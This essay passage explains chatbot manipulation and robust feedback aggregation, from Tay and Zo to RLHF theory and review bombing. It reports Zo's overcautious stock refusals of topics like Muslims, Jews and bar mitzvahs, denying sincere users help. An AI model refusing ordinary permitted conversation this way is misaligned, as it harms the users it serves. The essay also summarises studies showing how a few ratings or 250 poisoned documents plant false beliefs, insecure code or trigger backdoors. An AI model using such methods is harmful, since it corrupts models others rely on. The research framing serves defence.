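Vanian, a reporter, thought the two bots had turned out so differently because of their environments. XiaoIce had drawn its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to do what Tay's attackers did. Microsoft didn't confirm this explanation, but it is plausible.

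By November 2016, Microsoft had confirmed that XiaoIce also filtered certain topics, but it wouldn't clarify whether these included politically sensitive ones (Lui, 2016). Other outlets had found that mentions of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre drew evasive answers or non sequiturs.

XiaoIce's design also differed from Tay's. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes a mixture of hand-written rules and trained components. In general conversation, earlier versions chose replies from a stored collection, and XiaoIce began to generate replies with a neural network only in August 2017. Most of its 230 special skills, such as telling a children's story, used hand-written templates. Microsoft tried each skill on recruited testers before releasing it, then tracked how often people used it and could withdraw it. These usage figures guided XiaoIce's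 development, and users' conversations supplied training data, but this gave a group of users far less immediate control than a command that makes a bot post a given sentence.

XiaoIce and Tay differed in censorship, filtering and design, so comparing them can't show which of these protected XiaoIce. A filter that deflects questions about Tiananmen also does so for sincere users as well as trolls.

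Microsoft relied on filters again for Zo, the English-language chatbot that followed Tay. When Zo launched in December, Fortune (2016) reported that it answered a question about Donald Trump by saying that people can say awful things when talking politics, so it didn't discuss the subject. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* gives the fullest description of the filters in use. Its writer talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, in 2017 and 2018, and found that any mention of Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East or a famous American politician set off a stock refusal, whatever the rest of the message was about.

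In the writer's most telling test, Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the message continued "for being Muslim", Zo's replies included a refusal to chat about religion and a complaint about politics. Zo dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly answer to a plan to go to church. If the user persisted with a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

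This is an opinion piece based on one person's tests, so it doesn't show how often Zo refused in this way. In the replies Quartz printed, Microsoft didn't dispute the examples. It said checks and balances protected Zo from exploitation, and it declined to explain why a bar mitzvah was off limits.

Quartz observed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched those of the attack on Tay. If so, the filter most affected the people the attackers had abused. A Muslim teenager who wanted to talk about being bullied was denied a sympathetic reply because strangers had posted slurs to a different chatbot two years earlier. The filter was also unreliable. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in a conversation with one of its reporters, although Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid religion. Microsoft said it had taken action to prevent such answers.

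Some of Zo's refusals softened shortly after Quartz contacted Microsoft. Zo stopped reacting so badly to the names of countries such as Iraq and Iran. When a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. Its responses to the other blocked subjects stayed the same. The timing suggests the journalist's enquiry prompted the change, though Microsoft said it also reviewed concerns from users.

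Pandorabots, another chatbot company, avoided both Tay's problem and Zo's by separating what a bot remembers for one user from what it learns for everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that its bots could remember details within a conversation, but a person had to approve anything they carried over to other users. She said organised 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. This is the company's own account, but human review would stop a flood of repeated slurs. It is harder to apply to millions of thumbs-ups that each look harmless.

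### One user's ratings

Tay's attackers could see the result within minutes. A user who wants to change what a current chatbot tells other people has to influence its next round of training, and may have only a thumbs-up button to do so. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether one ordinary user could plant a false claim this way.

Their imagined attacker can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but cannot write the reply. A thumbs-up only reinforces something the model has already produced, so the attack can't work if the model never states the false claim, and is unnecessary if it always does. The attacker therefore sets up a conversation in which the model might give either a true answer or a false one, and rewards the false one whenever it appears. When the researchers tried such set-ups on GPT-5, it gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time,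 but they didn't train GPT-5 on the results.

They did train models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The main experiments used a method called KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs instead of comparisons. For each rating, training tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

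Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model, so it rises as the answer becomes more likely. z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting behaviour, and β sets how quickly the loss responds. Reducing the loss makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. The formula does not depend on who gave the rating or whether anyone else agreed.

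In the first test, the false claim was that an imaginary animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent from the attacker and the rest ordinary feedback from a public dataset. Before and after training, they asked it to choose between the false claim and a true statement. It chose the false claim 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 per cent after. When the attacker's conversations had also included the question used in the test, the figure after training was 65 per cent.

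| False content | Attacker's examples | Method | Chose it before training | Chose it afterwards | Produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ones | KTO | 34% | 73% | Not reported |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | Not reported | 53% | 60% |
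| Imaginary animal | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

The test with 10,000 ordinary examples is the most worrying for a developer who hopes that honest users will dilute an attack. The attacker supplied about 1 per cent of the data, and the model still chose the fake financial news 73 per cent of the time. Small models often guess wrongly about financial news, and one that nobody had tampered with chose the fake news 34 per cent of the time, so the attack added 39 percentage points. Across these tests, the number of false examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so such a routine check would have missed the attack.

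Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback failed to cancel the false examples because it concerned other topics. This is plausible given the formula, since a thumbs-up for a recipe pushes the model towards good recipes and hardly affects its answers about wags. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also trained on the data only once, in batches of a fixed size, so extra recipes added more training steps without making the steps about wags any smaller. They did not test their hypothesis by adding users who rated the false claim down.

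The attack had much less effect on open-ended answers. When asked what a wag was, without two statements to choose from, the model reverted to its original answer, even when the attacker had supplied 40 per cent of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, it gave a false answer 16 per cent of the time, but the attacker had supplied half the examples and so was no longer a small minority. People usually ask chatbots open questions, so for false facts the multiple-choice figures overstate the practical danger.

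The exception was computer code, where the model wrote code that skipped a security check in 60 per cent of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write both the secure and the insecure version, and the ratings only had to change which one it was more likely to write.

The choice of training method also made a large difference. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the figures were 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open-ended ones. This suggests that the attack may work to some extent under DPO, but much less well than under KTO. The paper calls the effects under the two methods comparable and concludes that the weakness doesn't depend on the method, which is a stronger claim than the figures support.

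A company might never train on an attacker's ratings this directly. The study simulated all its data and put every false example straight into the training set. Meta's process for its AI characters would probably have weakened the attack, since it thins out near-duplicates and uses predicted ratings only to help rank candidate answers. Other companies may filter more or less than Meta, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate commercial safeguards.

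### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger study of pretraining, the earlier stage of training when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers often do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

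The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case the behaviour was harmless, as the model would only write gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, a share more than twenty times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

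Souly and colleagues argue that large models may be easier to poison, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same few hundred documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

They also found the pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

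These attackers wrote the training examples themselves, which gave them more power than a user with a thumbs-up button. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full process that turns a model into a product. When they continued training on clean text alone, a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

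### When a few consistent ratings are enough

In the example of a thousand raters, the 30 objectors lost because they were only 3 per cent of the total. Studies by Hillel and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues found that an attacker's share of the data hardly mattered. The results probably differ because the other 970 raters were judging the same answer as the objectors, whereas most of the clean data in the two studies had nothing to do with the attacker's subject. A trigger phrase is an extreme case, because almost nobody else uses it.

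The Bradley–Terry model shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people prefer a false answer to a true one, *n* people prefer the true one, and training treats these two answers separately from all others. The reward model then predicts that someone will prefer the false answer with probability 100 / (100 + *n*). If nobody prefers the true answer, this probability climbs towards 100 per cent, and adding 10,000 ratings about other subjects changes nothing. It falls to 91 per cent if ten people prefer the true answer, 50 per cent if 100 do, and 10 per cent if 900 do. Real models generalise from one subject to another, so the true figures would differ, but opposition on the same subject should count for far more than ordinary feedback on others.

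A sincere minority could benefit from this as much as an attacker. Suppose a chatbot uses a demeaning name for a small community, and a hundred of its members consistently mark that name down and the community's own name up. If no one else rates these answers, the members might change the model even though they are a tiny fraction of its users. A hundred people who wanted to bring the demeaning name back could use the same method. The result for computer code is mildly encouraging for the community, because its members would also be asking the model to prefer one thing it already knows over another. However, Hillel and colleagues tested only false facts and bad code, and ratings based on moral objections may have different effects.

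The members would also lose their advantage once other users noticed the dispute and began to rate the answers the other way, because the members would then be heavily outnumbered. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a subject that nobody else rates, but the members have to object to whichever answers demean them.

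## Why a rule that resists attackers can also ignore honest minorities

A developer worried about poisoned ratings may want an aggregation rule that gives little weight to any small group whose feedback differs sharply from everyone else's. That rule would weaken many attacks, but it would also give little weight to members of a small community who object to a demeaning name. Researchers have proved theorems about this conflict, all using roughly the same argument.

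### The argument

1. An aggregation rule's result depends only on the feedback it receives.
2. Attackers can send the same feedback that an honest minority would send.
3. When they do, the rule gives the same result for both groups.
4. The right result differs, because the honest minority should have some influence and the attackers should have none.
5. The rule therefore gives a wrong result for at least one of the two groups.

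In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider training a model on many computers at once. They argue that when one computer sends a "weird" update, the server that combines the updates cannot tell whether that computer belongs to an attacker or holds unusual and valuable data.

Suppose 100 accounts rate how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 10. Ninety give it 0 and ten give it 10. If everyone is honest, the right average is 1. If the ten are fakes, the average among honest accounts is 0. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the mean is 1 and the median is 0 either way. A rule that returned 0.5 would be off by 0.5 in each case, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

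The developer can choose a rule that responds to the ten accounts or one that ignores them, but either can be wrong. A developer whose main aim is to resist attackers will choose a rule like the median, which gives the wrong result when the ten are honest.

Attackers can imitate an honest minority most easily when the feedback is a click, since one thumbs-down looks like any other. Written reasons are harder to fake because attackers have to know what members of the minority would say, though attackers can also reword a real complaint.

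### A limit on every method

Karimireddy and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many computers, called workers, help train one model without handing over their data. Each worker calculates from its own data how the model should change, then sends this update to a central server. Some workers, called Byzantine, may send anything at all because of a fault or an attack. Like the server, a developer who collects ratings combines contributions from sources they can't inspect.

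Their theorem uses two quantities. The first, δ, is the largest share of workers that may be attackers. The second, ζ², measures how much honest workers differ from each other, as the average squared distance between an honest worker's update and the average honest update. For any training method, there is some set of workers for which

squared error ≥ constant × δ × ζ².

The proof has the same structure as the example of the 100 accounts. It describes one set of updates that could come either from honest workers with unusual data or from attackers imitating them, and shows that the right model differs between the two cases. The constant in the proof is 1/4, and in the example δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9 if everyone is honest, so the bound is 0.225. The smallest squared error any rule can guarantee in the example is slightly higher, at 0.5² = 0.25.

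The proof uses very simple training problems, each with a single best answer, so the error doesn't come from the difficulty of training. Longer training doesn't reduce it. The bound disappears if all honest workers have the same data, or if the method doesn't have to tolerate any attackers. But δ is the share of attackers the method must be able to withstand, which may be higher than the share actually present. In the honest version of the example there are no attackers, but a rule that guards against ten still gets the average wrong.

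This is a worst-case result. Every method fails by at least this much on some set of workers, but it may do far better on other sets.

### Rare digits

The same researchers also tested robust rules without any attackers. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, after making some digits much rarer than others. Each digit had about half as many images as the next most common one, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. According to the paper's appendix, they sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among 24 workers. About twelve workers would therefore have held only the most common digit, and the seven rarest digits would have shared about three workers.

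They compared averaging with four robust rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately across the updates. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. Centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attackers | The same, with bucketing | Accuracy under a copying attack | The same, with bucketing |
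|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

With no attackers, averaging scored 98.75 per cent and the coordinate-wise median scored 80.36 per cent. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with the weaker rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because the digits were as unevenly distributed in the test images as in the training images. A model that recognised only the three most common digits could score about 87 per cent on such a test, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy might not notice that it failed on the other seven.

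When the researchers gave every worker a similar mixture of images, all five rules scored at least 97.7 per cent, so the median had failed because the rare digits belonged to a few unusual workers. This result is fairly direct evidence that a rule can ignore honest minorities without any attack, although the researchers had made the digit frequencies far more unequal than in MNIST. Every image in the test also had a known right answer, which a developer who receives a moral objection does not have.

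### Copying an honest worker

The table's right-hand columns come from a separate, shorter training run in which all digits were equally common and five of the 25 workers were attackers. All five attackers sent exact copies of one honest worker's updates. A filter that looks for suspicious updates can't remove these copies without also removing the honest original.

The attackers found the direction in which the honest updates differed most, then copied a worker whose update lay far out in that direction. The copies made that worker's data seem six times as common as it was. Under this attack, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.33 per cent and the coordinate-wise median's to 64.27 per cent. Simple averaging did best, at 92.73 per cent.

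Here, three rules designed to resist attackers did more harm than the attack could have done to a plain average. Averaging still isn't safe in general, because a single bad input can shift the result by any amount. In a feedback system, someone could carry out the same attack by copying the ratings of one unusual but sincere user.

### Clipping and bucketing

Centred clipping kept 98.78 per cent accuracy on the rare digits, so a robust rule doesn't have to lose them. It starts with a guess *v* at the average and computes

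result = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / |xᵢ − v|),

where xᵢ is one worker's update, n is the number of workers and τ is the clipping radius. An update that lies within τ of the guess counts in full. One that lies further away still pulls in its own direction, but only as hard as an update at distance τ.

Suppose the guess is 0 in the example of the 100 accounts. With τ at 10, the rule returns 1, the same as the mean. It returns 0.5 with τ at 5, and 0.1 with τ at 1. Clipping therefore lets the developer choose how much influence ten unusual accounts can have, but the choice applies equally to honest and fake accounts. The right radius also depends on how much honest contributors differ, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple formula that worked well in their tests, and they describe setting the radius automatically as an open problem.

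Their other remedy, bucketing, randomly sorts the workers into small groups, averages each group's updates and applies a robust rule to the averages. Groups of two were enough to raise the coordinate-wise median from 80.36 to 95.59 per cent on the rare digits. The averages vary less than the original updates do, so a robust rule is less likely to treat honest variation as an outlier.

Bucketing weakens protection against attackers, because a single attacker spoils the average of its whole group. With groups of *s* workers, the share of group averages that are corrupted can be up to *s* times the attackers' share of workers. Suppose the developer sorts the 100 accounts into ten groups of ten and takes the median of the group averages. Most groups will contain at least one of the ten unusual accounts, so the result will usually be about 1. That is right if the ten are honest, but the developer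 has lost most of the protection against ten fakes.

### Tighter bounds

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) criticised bucketing because an unlucky random grouping can leave it highly vulnerable to attackers. They proposed replacing each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, where n is the total number of updates and f is the most that may come from attackers. They proved that this step, followed by a standard robust rule, keeps the error within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum whenever fewer than half the workers are attackers.

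A method can be optimal in this sense and still ignore a minority. In the example, where n is 100 and f is 10, each of the 90 accounts that gave 0 is averaged only with others that gave 0, so its value stays at 0. Each of the ten that gave 10 is averaged with the other nine and 80 zeros, which gives about 1.1. The median of the new values is still 0. The method is optimal because its worst error is of the same order as the smallest possible, which doesn't require it to separate honest outliers from fakes.

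Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a more realistic measure of disagreement. They allow honest workers' updates to vary by a fixed amount G², plus an amount that grows as the model moves away from its best setting, at a rate of B². If f of n workers are attackers, they proved that no method can guarantee anything unless

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²),

and that even then the error can be at least

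(1 / 8μ) × G² × f / (n − (2 + B²) × f),

where μ describes how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point. With B² at 0, a method can in principle withstand any share of attackers below half. With B² at 1 the limit is a third, and with B² at 8 it is a tenth. If ten of 100 workers are attackers, the last factor in the formula is 0.125 when B² is 0 and 1 when B² is 7. When B² reaches 8, no guarantee is possible.

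The proof has two opposed groups of workers, equal in size, and a larger group that is almost indifferent. Either opposed group might be the attackers, so there are two possible right answers, and the less the larger group cares, the further apart those answers can be. A feedback system could face a similar situation on an obscure subject, where two small groups disagree and most other users have no strong view.

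Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separated the total error into a part that shrinks as training continues and a part that never goes away, which they call the Byzantine error. The lower bound on the Byzantine error grows in proportion to ζ and to the square root of δ. They also designed methods that come close to the lower bounds for both parts, so another algorithm could do only slightly better under the same assumptions. All these bounds describe worst cases.

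The permanent error can disappear when one of the assumptions fails, as it often does. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this can happen if honest workers disagree less and less as the model improves, and if their disagreement is small enough given the share of attackers. Disagreement shrinks in this way when a model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once. A good digit recogniser can learn both common and rare digits, so near the end of training honest updates become similar and an attacker's updates stand out.

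For user feedback, the equivalent condition is that some answer satisfies every honest user. If a small change of wording removes an insult and the majority doesn't mind, the model can satisfy both groups. But if the majority wants a phrase that the minority finds demeaning, the model can't satisfy both, however much capacity it has.

### What it costs to resist fake raters

These theorems assume a fixed set of workers, but someone who wants to influence a website can often open more accounts. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises their work on this problem for recommender systems, which use past ratings to predict what each person will like.

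The Influence Limiter algorithm makes each account earn its influence. Suppose the system is predicting what Ana will think of a film, and another user's rating changes that prediction. When Ana later rates the film herself, the system checks whether the change improved the prediction. It then limits the other user's influence on the next film, so that the harm they could do never exceeds the good they have already done plus a small allowance. If an attacker has n fake accounts and each account's allowance is c/n, the attacker can do at most c of damage in total, however many films they rate.

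Genuine newcomers start with the same small allowance as fake ones, so the system wastes some of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information it discards from each genuine rater is at most on the order of log(n/c), where n is the number of fakes. They also proved that every algorithm with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case, which is about log n for a fixed c.

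Because of the logarithm, the number of useful ratings an account needs to reach full influence grows slowly as its starting influence shrinks. As a simplification, suppose each useful rating doubles an account's influence. An account that starts at a thousandth of full influence then needs about ten useful ratings to reach it, and one that starts at a millionth needs about twenty.

To prove that the loss is unavoidable, Resnick and Sami considered fake accounts that rate at random. Some will be right for a while by luck, and the system needs many ratings to tell a lucky guesser from someone who knows the subject. Until then, it has to limit the influence of both. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the system must discard everything genuine raters contribute.

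The loss may hardly matter for a person who rates hundreds of films. But a chatbot user who complains only when an answer demeans them may send two or three ratings a year, and could stop long before earning any influence.

The Influence Limiter also treats Ana's later rating as correct. This makes sense for films, because the aim is to predict what Ana will like. But if she doesn't notice that an AI's answer demeans a minority, a low rating from a member of that minority who does notice makes the prediction for her less accurate, and that member loses influence. The theorem also counts only immediate damage, not the effect a false rating may have on later predictions.

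### Voting rules that resist false names

Resnick and Sami cite related work by Conitzer on voting rules that resist fake accounts. A vote between two answers, A and B, shows how restrictive such a rule has to be.

Suppose a voting rule chooses between answers A and B, and nobody can gain by voting from a second account or by not voting. If a second vote for A made A more likely to win, A's supporters would gain by opening second accounts. If it made A less likely to win, an honest supporter who arrived second would do better not to vote. So once A has one vote, further votes for it can't change its chance of winning, and the same is true of B. The rule can therefore respond only to whether each answer has any supporters.

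If the rule also treats the two answers equally, every divided vote ends in a coin toss, whether the split is 500 to 500 or 970 to 30. Thirty honest objectors would have an even chance of winning, but so would a single troll with one account. The rule resists fake accounts by ignoring how many people support each answer, so it is useless for finding out what most people want.

Creating a fake account usually takes money, or at least time. Resnick and Sami describe a proposal by Wagman and Conitzer that relies on this and limits how much each account can change the chances of each outcome. Extra votes can then count for something, as long as one more vote is worth less to an attacker than the money or time needed to create the account. Making accounts harder to create therefore allows the rule to respond more to the number of honest voters, though a high price could also keep out poorer users.

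### Real people who misreport

Even if every account belongs to a different real person, people may still lie about their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied preference tuning under this assumption in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that with *k* labellers (the people who compare answers), any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labellers no incentive to lie, can produce as little as 1/*k* of the greatest possible total benefit.

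The proof relies on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's 1970s theorem about voting. If a voting rule is strategyproof, involves no chance and lets at least three options win, it must always choose one particular voter's favourite. A later version covers rules that use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof, it can only pick at random between rules that follow one voter and rules that always choose from the same two options.

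Kleine Buening and colleagues then construct a case in which all such rules do badly. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. They all value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise brings a total benefit of 9.9, while any one person's favourite brings about 1. A rule that follows one labeller picks that labeller's favourite. A rule restricted to two fixed answers does no better, because the researchers can add many possible compromises and vary which one is popular, so the fixed pair usually won't include it.

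Random dictatorship is one of these rules, and it would produce about a tenth of the possible benefit here. It does much better in more ordinary cases. If nine of the ten labellers share a favourite, it chooses that answer 90 per cent of the time. The theorem is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real preferences resemble those in the proof.

Methods that aren't strategyproof have their own worst cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the worst-served group. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two people, while answer B is worth 0.75 to the first person and 0.375 to the second. The method picks A, because the worse-off person gets 0.5 from A but only 0.375 from B. If the first person pretends that A is worth nothing to them, B wins. The researchers also construct a case in which a single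 liar reduces total benefit almost to zero under another method, which is meant to maximise it.

### An escape that uses medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that avoids their impossibility result under extra assumptions. It represents each labeller's preferences as weights on features of an answer, such as detail or formality. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it uses the least favourable values that fit the data.

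The main assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. In that case, someone who wants more detail gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median doesn't move when a person already above it reports an even higher weight. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The independence assumption is strong for written answers, where changing one feature often changes others.

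The method could also overlook a minority with strong feelings. The proof that its results are near-optimal assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labellers grows. This holds if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not in general.

Suppose 97 labellers slightly like a phrase, with a weight of 0.1, and three find it deeply demeaning, with a weight of −10. The average weight is about −0.2, so removing the phrase would increase total benefit. But the median is 0.1, so the method keeps it. Both figures would be the same with ten times as many labellers in the same proportions.

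### Giving different people different results

The 100 accounts in the first example had to share one result. If the system can give different results to different people, it may not need to decide which group is honest.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other or whether to try things such as films and restaurants. It guarantees that any set of honest users will do nearly as well as if they had known from the start which choices were best for them. The guarantee applies to every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. Each user may do worse while the system learns, but in the worst case this shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions and doesn't depend on the number of users.

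Fake accounts can praise a bad restaurant to each other without changing everyone else's recommendations very much. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, but does not eliminate it, so someone with many accounts can do more harm.

Personalizing results works well when a complaint is about what the person receives. A chatbot can stop telling jokes to a user who dislikes them. But people who object that an answer demeans them usually care about what other users read too. If the system hides the answer only from the objectors, everyone else still sees it, and the objectors may no longer know that it is there.

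### A small trusted sample

A developer can also use information from outside the feedback stream to tell the honest case from the fake one. For example, they can interview a few of the ten unusual accounts' owners to check whether they are real people who mean what they say.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues explain why this information matters. When computers train a model together without a central server, each honest computer can compare the others' updates with its own, which it can rely on. A central server has no reliable update to use in this way. A few people whom the developer has chosen and checked would provide that point of comparison.

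*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that even when most of a dataset is unreliable, a method can sometimes produce a short list of possible answers that includes an accurate one. A small amount of trusted data can then show which answer to use. This works only if the trusted data come from the group whose answer the developer wants to learn.

A small minority can easily fail to meet that condition. If 3 per cent of users share an objection, a random sample of 50 trusted users has about a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. With 100 users, the chance is about 5 per cent. The developer can avoid this by choosing people from the community that the complaint concerns, but first has to know which community that is. The sample can establish that the objectors exist and are sincere, but not that they are right.

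### When attacks are rare

The lower bounds on error, lost information and total benefit all concern worst cases, so a developer can't tell from them how large a rule's losses will be in ordinary use. Those losses depend partly on how often unusual feedback comes from attackers.

Suppose that when ten of 100 accounts disagree sharply with the rest, they are fake 10 per cent of the time. The median's average squared error is then 0.9, because it is wrong by 1 whenever the ten are honest. The mean's is 0.1, because it is wrong by 1 only when they are fake. The best choice is to return 0.9 every time, which has an average squared error of 0.09. If the ten were fake 90 per cent of the time, the median's error would be 0.1 and the mean's would be 0.9.

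A developer who could estimate this rate for different subjects could therefore do much better than the worst case suggests. But the rate may change, because attackers who learn that a system gives weight to small groups on some subject have more reason to attack it there. The developer would need to keep checking samples of unusual feedback and adjusting the rule.

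## Review bombing: complaint, protest or abuse

Online shops and review sites have dealt for years with review bombing, a sudden mass of negative reviews. Some definitions include a motive. Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, uses the term only when reviewers aim to lower a game's score, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) describes a coordinated group that wants to manipulate public opinion. But staff who see a thousand angry reviews in a day don't yet know what the reviewers want or whether they coordinated.

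The label also merges the questions of whether the reviewers are real customers, whether they mean what they say, and whether their complaint is about the product. The answers can differ, as when someone who has never bought a game sincerely objects to how its maker treats staff, or a paying customer gives a score of zero without meaning it.

### Five disputes

In May 2024, Sony announced that Steam players of the shooter Helldivers 2 would have to link a PlayStation Network account. Steam sold the game in many countries where Sony didn't offer the network, and some players worried about the network's security. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within 48 hours. Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that have the game, so the change could affect the people who posted them. Sony dropped the plan within days, and players then organised an effort to remove the negative reviews.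 At least some reviewers had used their ratings to press for a specific change and had no lasting objection to the game.

The film review site Rotten Tomatoes used to ask people before a film's release whether they wanted to see it. In February 2019, the share who wanted to see the superhero film Captain Marvel fell below 30 per cent. Many comments attacked its lead actor, Brie Larson, who had called for more diversity among film journalists. The site had asked only whether people wanted to see the film, so "no" could be an honest answer even though the public hadn't seen it. The film later earned more than $1.1 billion.

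In June 2023, the novelist Elizabeth Gilbert announced The Snow Forest, a novel set in Soviet Siberia and due out in 2024. Hundreds of people gave it one star on the book site Goodreads before they could have read it, many because they objected to a new novel set in Russia while Russia was at war with Ukraine. Gilbert withdrew the book within a week, citing the anger and pain of Ukrainian readers. The ratings could be good evidence that the announcement had hurt people, but they were no evidence of how the book portrayed Russia.

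Hearts of Iron IV, a strategy game about the Second World War, was review-bombed in September 2026. Moderators of its official server on the chat service Discord had removed a Turkish player whose profile picture was a photograph of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish Republic. One moderator called Atatürk a "controversial figure". Halk TV's *Atatürk'ü sansürlemeye kalkan Paradox çark etti ama beklenen özür hala gelmedi* reports that only 7 per cent of the more than 25,000 Steam reviews from the previous 30 days were positive, and that Valve marked the activity as off-topic. On 24 September the game's director admitted that its publisher, Paradox, had inconsistently applied its rule on photographs of real people. The director promised to review the rule and the bans, but didn't apologise for the moderator's phrase.

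That admission supports the complaint about unequal treatment. It doesn't support the historian Emrah Safa Gürkan's further claim, quoted in Yeniçağ's *Dünyaca ünlü strateji oyunu Atatürk ayıbından geri döndü*, that nothing about Atatürk is historically controversial. Gürkan, who had played the game for more than 6,000 hours, announced a boycott. A campaign can combine a sound complaint with a doubtful one, and many who join it may not distinguish between them.

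The fifth case may have involved only one person. In February 2020, the user score of the adventure game AI: The Somnium Files collapsed on Metacritic, which collects ratings from critics and users. A forum user claimed to have caused the drop alone, partly because he disliked the game's treatment of one character and partly to prove that Metacritic had no protection against such manipulation. He also claimed to have raised two other games' scores.

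| Dispute | Real customers? | Sincere? | About the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldivers 2 | Yes | Probably | Yes, a new condition for playing it |
| Captain Marvel | No, it wasn't out | Unclear | Mostly about the lead actor |
| The Snow Forest | No, it wasn't out | Probably | About its setting and timing |
| Hearts of Iron IV | Yes | Probably | Mostly about its chat server |
| AI: The Somnium Files | One person, by his own account | A real grievance, but false numbers | Partly |

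### How the reviews differ from ordinary ones

Cantone and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of a single case, using Metacritic reviews of the video game The Last of Us Part II. The game came out on 19 June 2020, and many early reviewers objected to its female leads and same-sex romance. The researchers collected 65,466 reviews and analysed the 51,120 in English.

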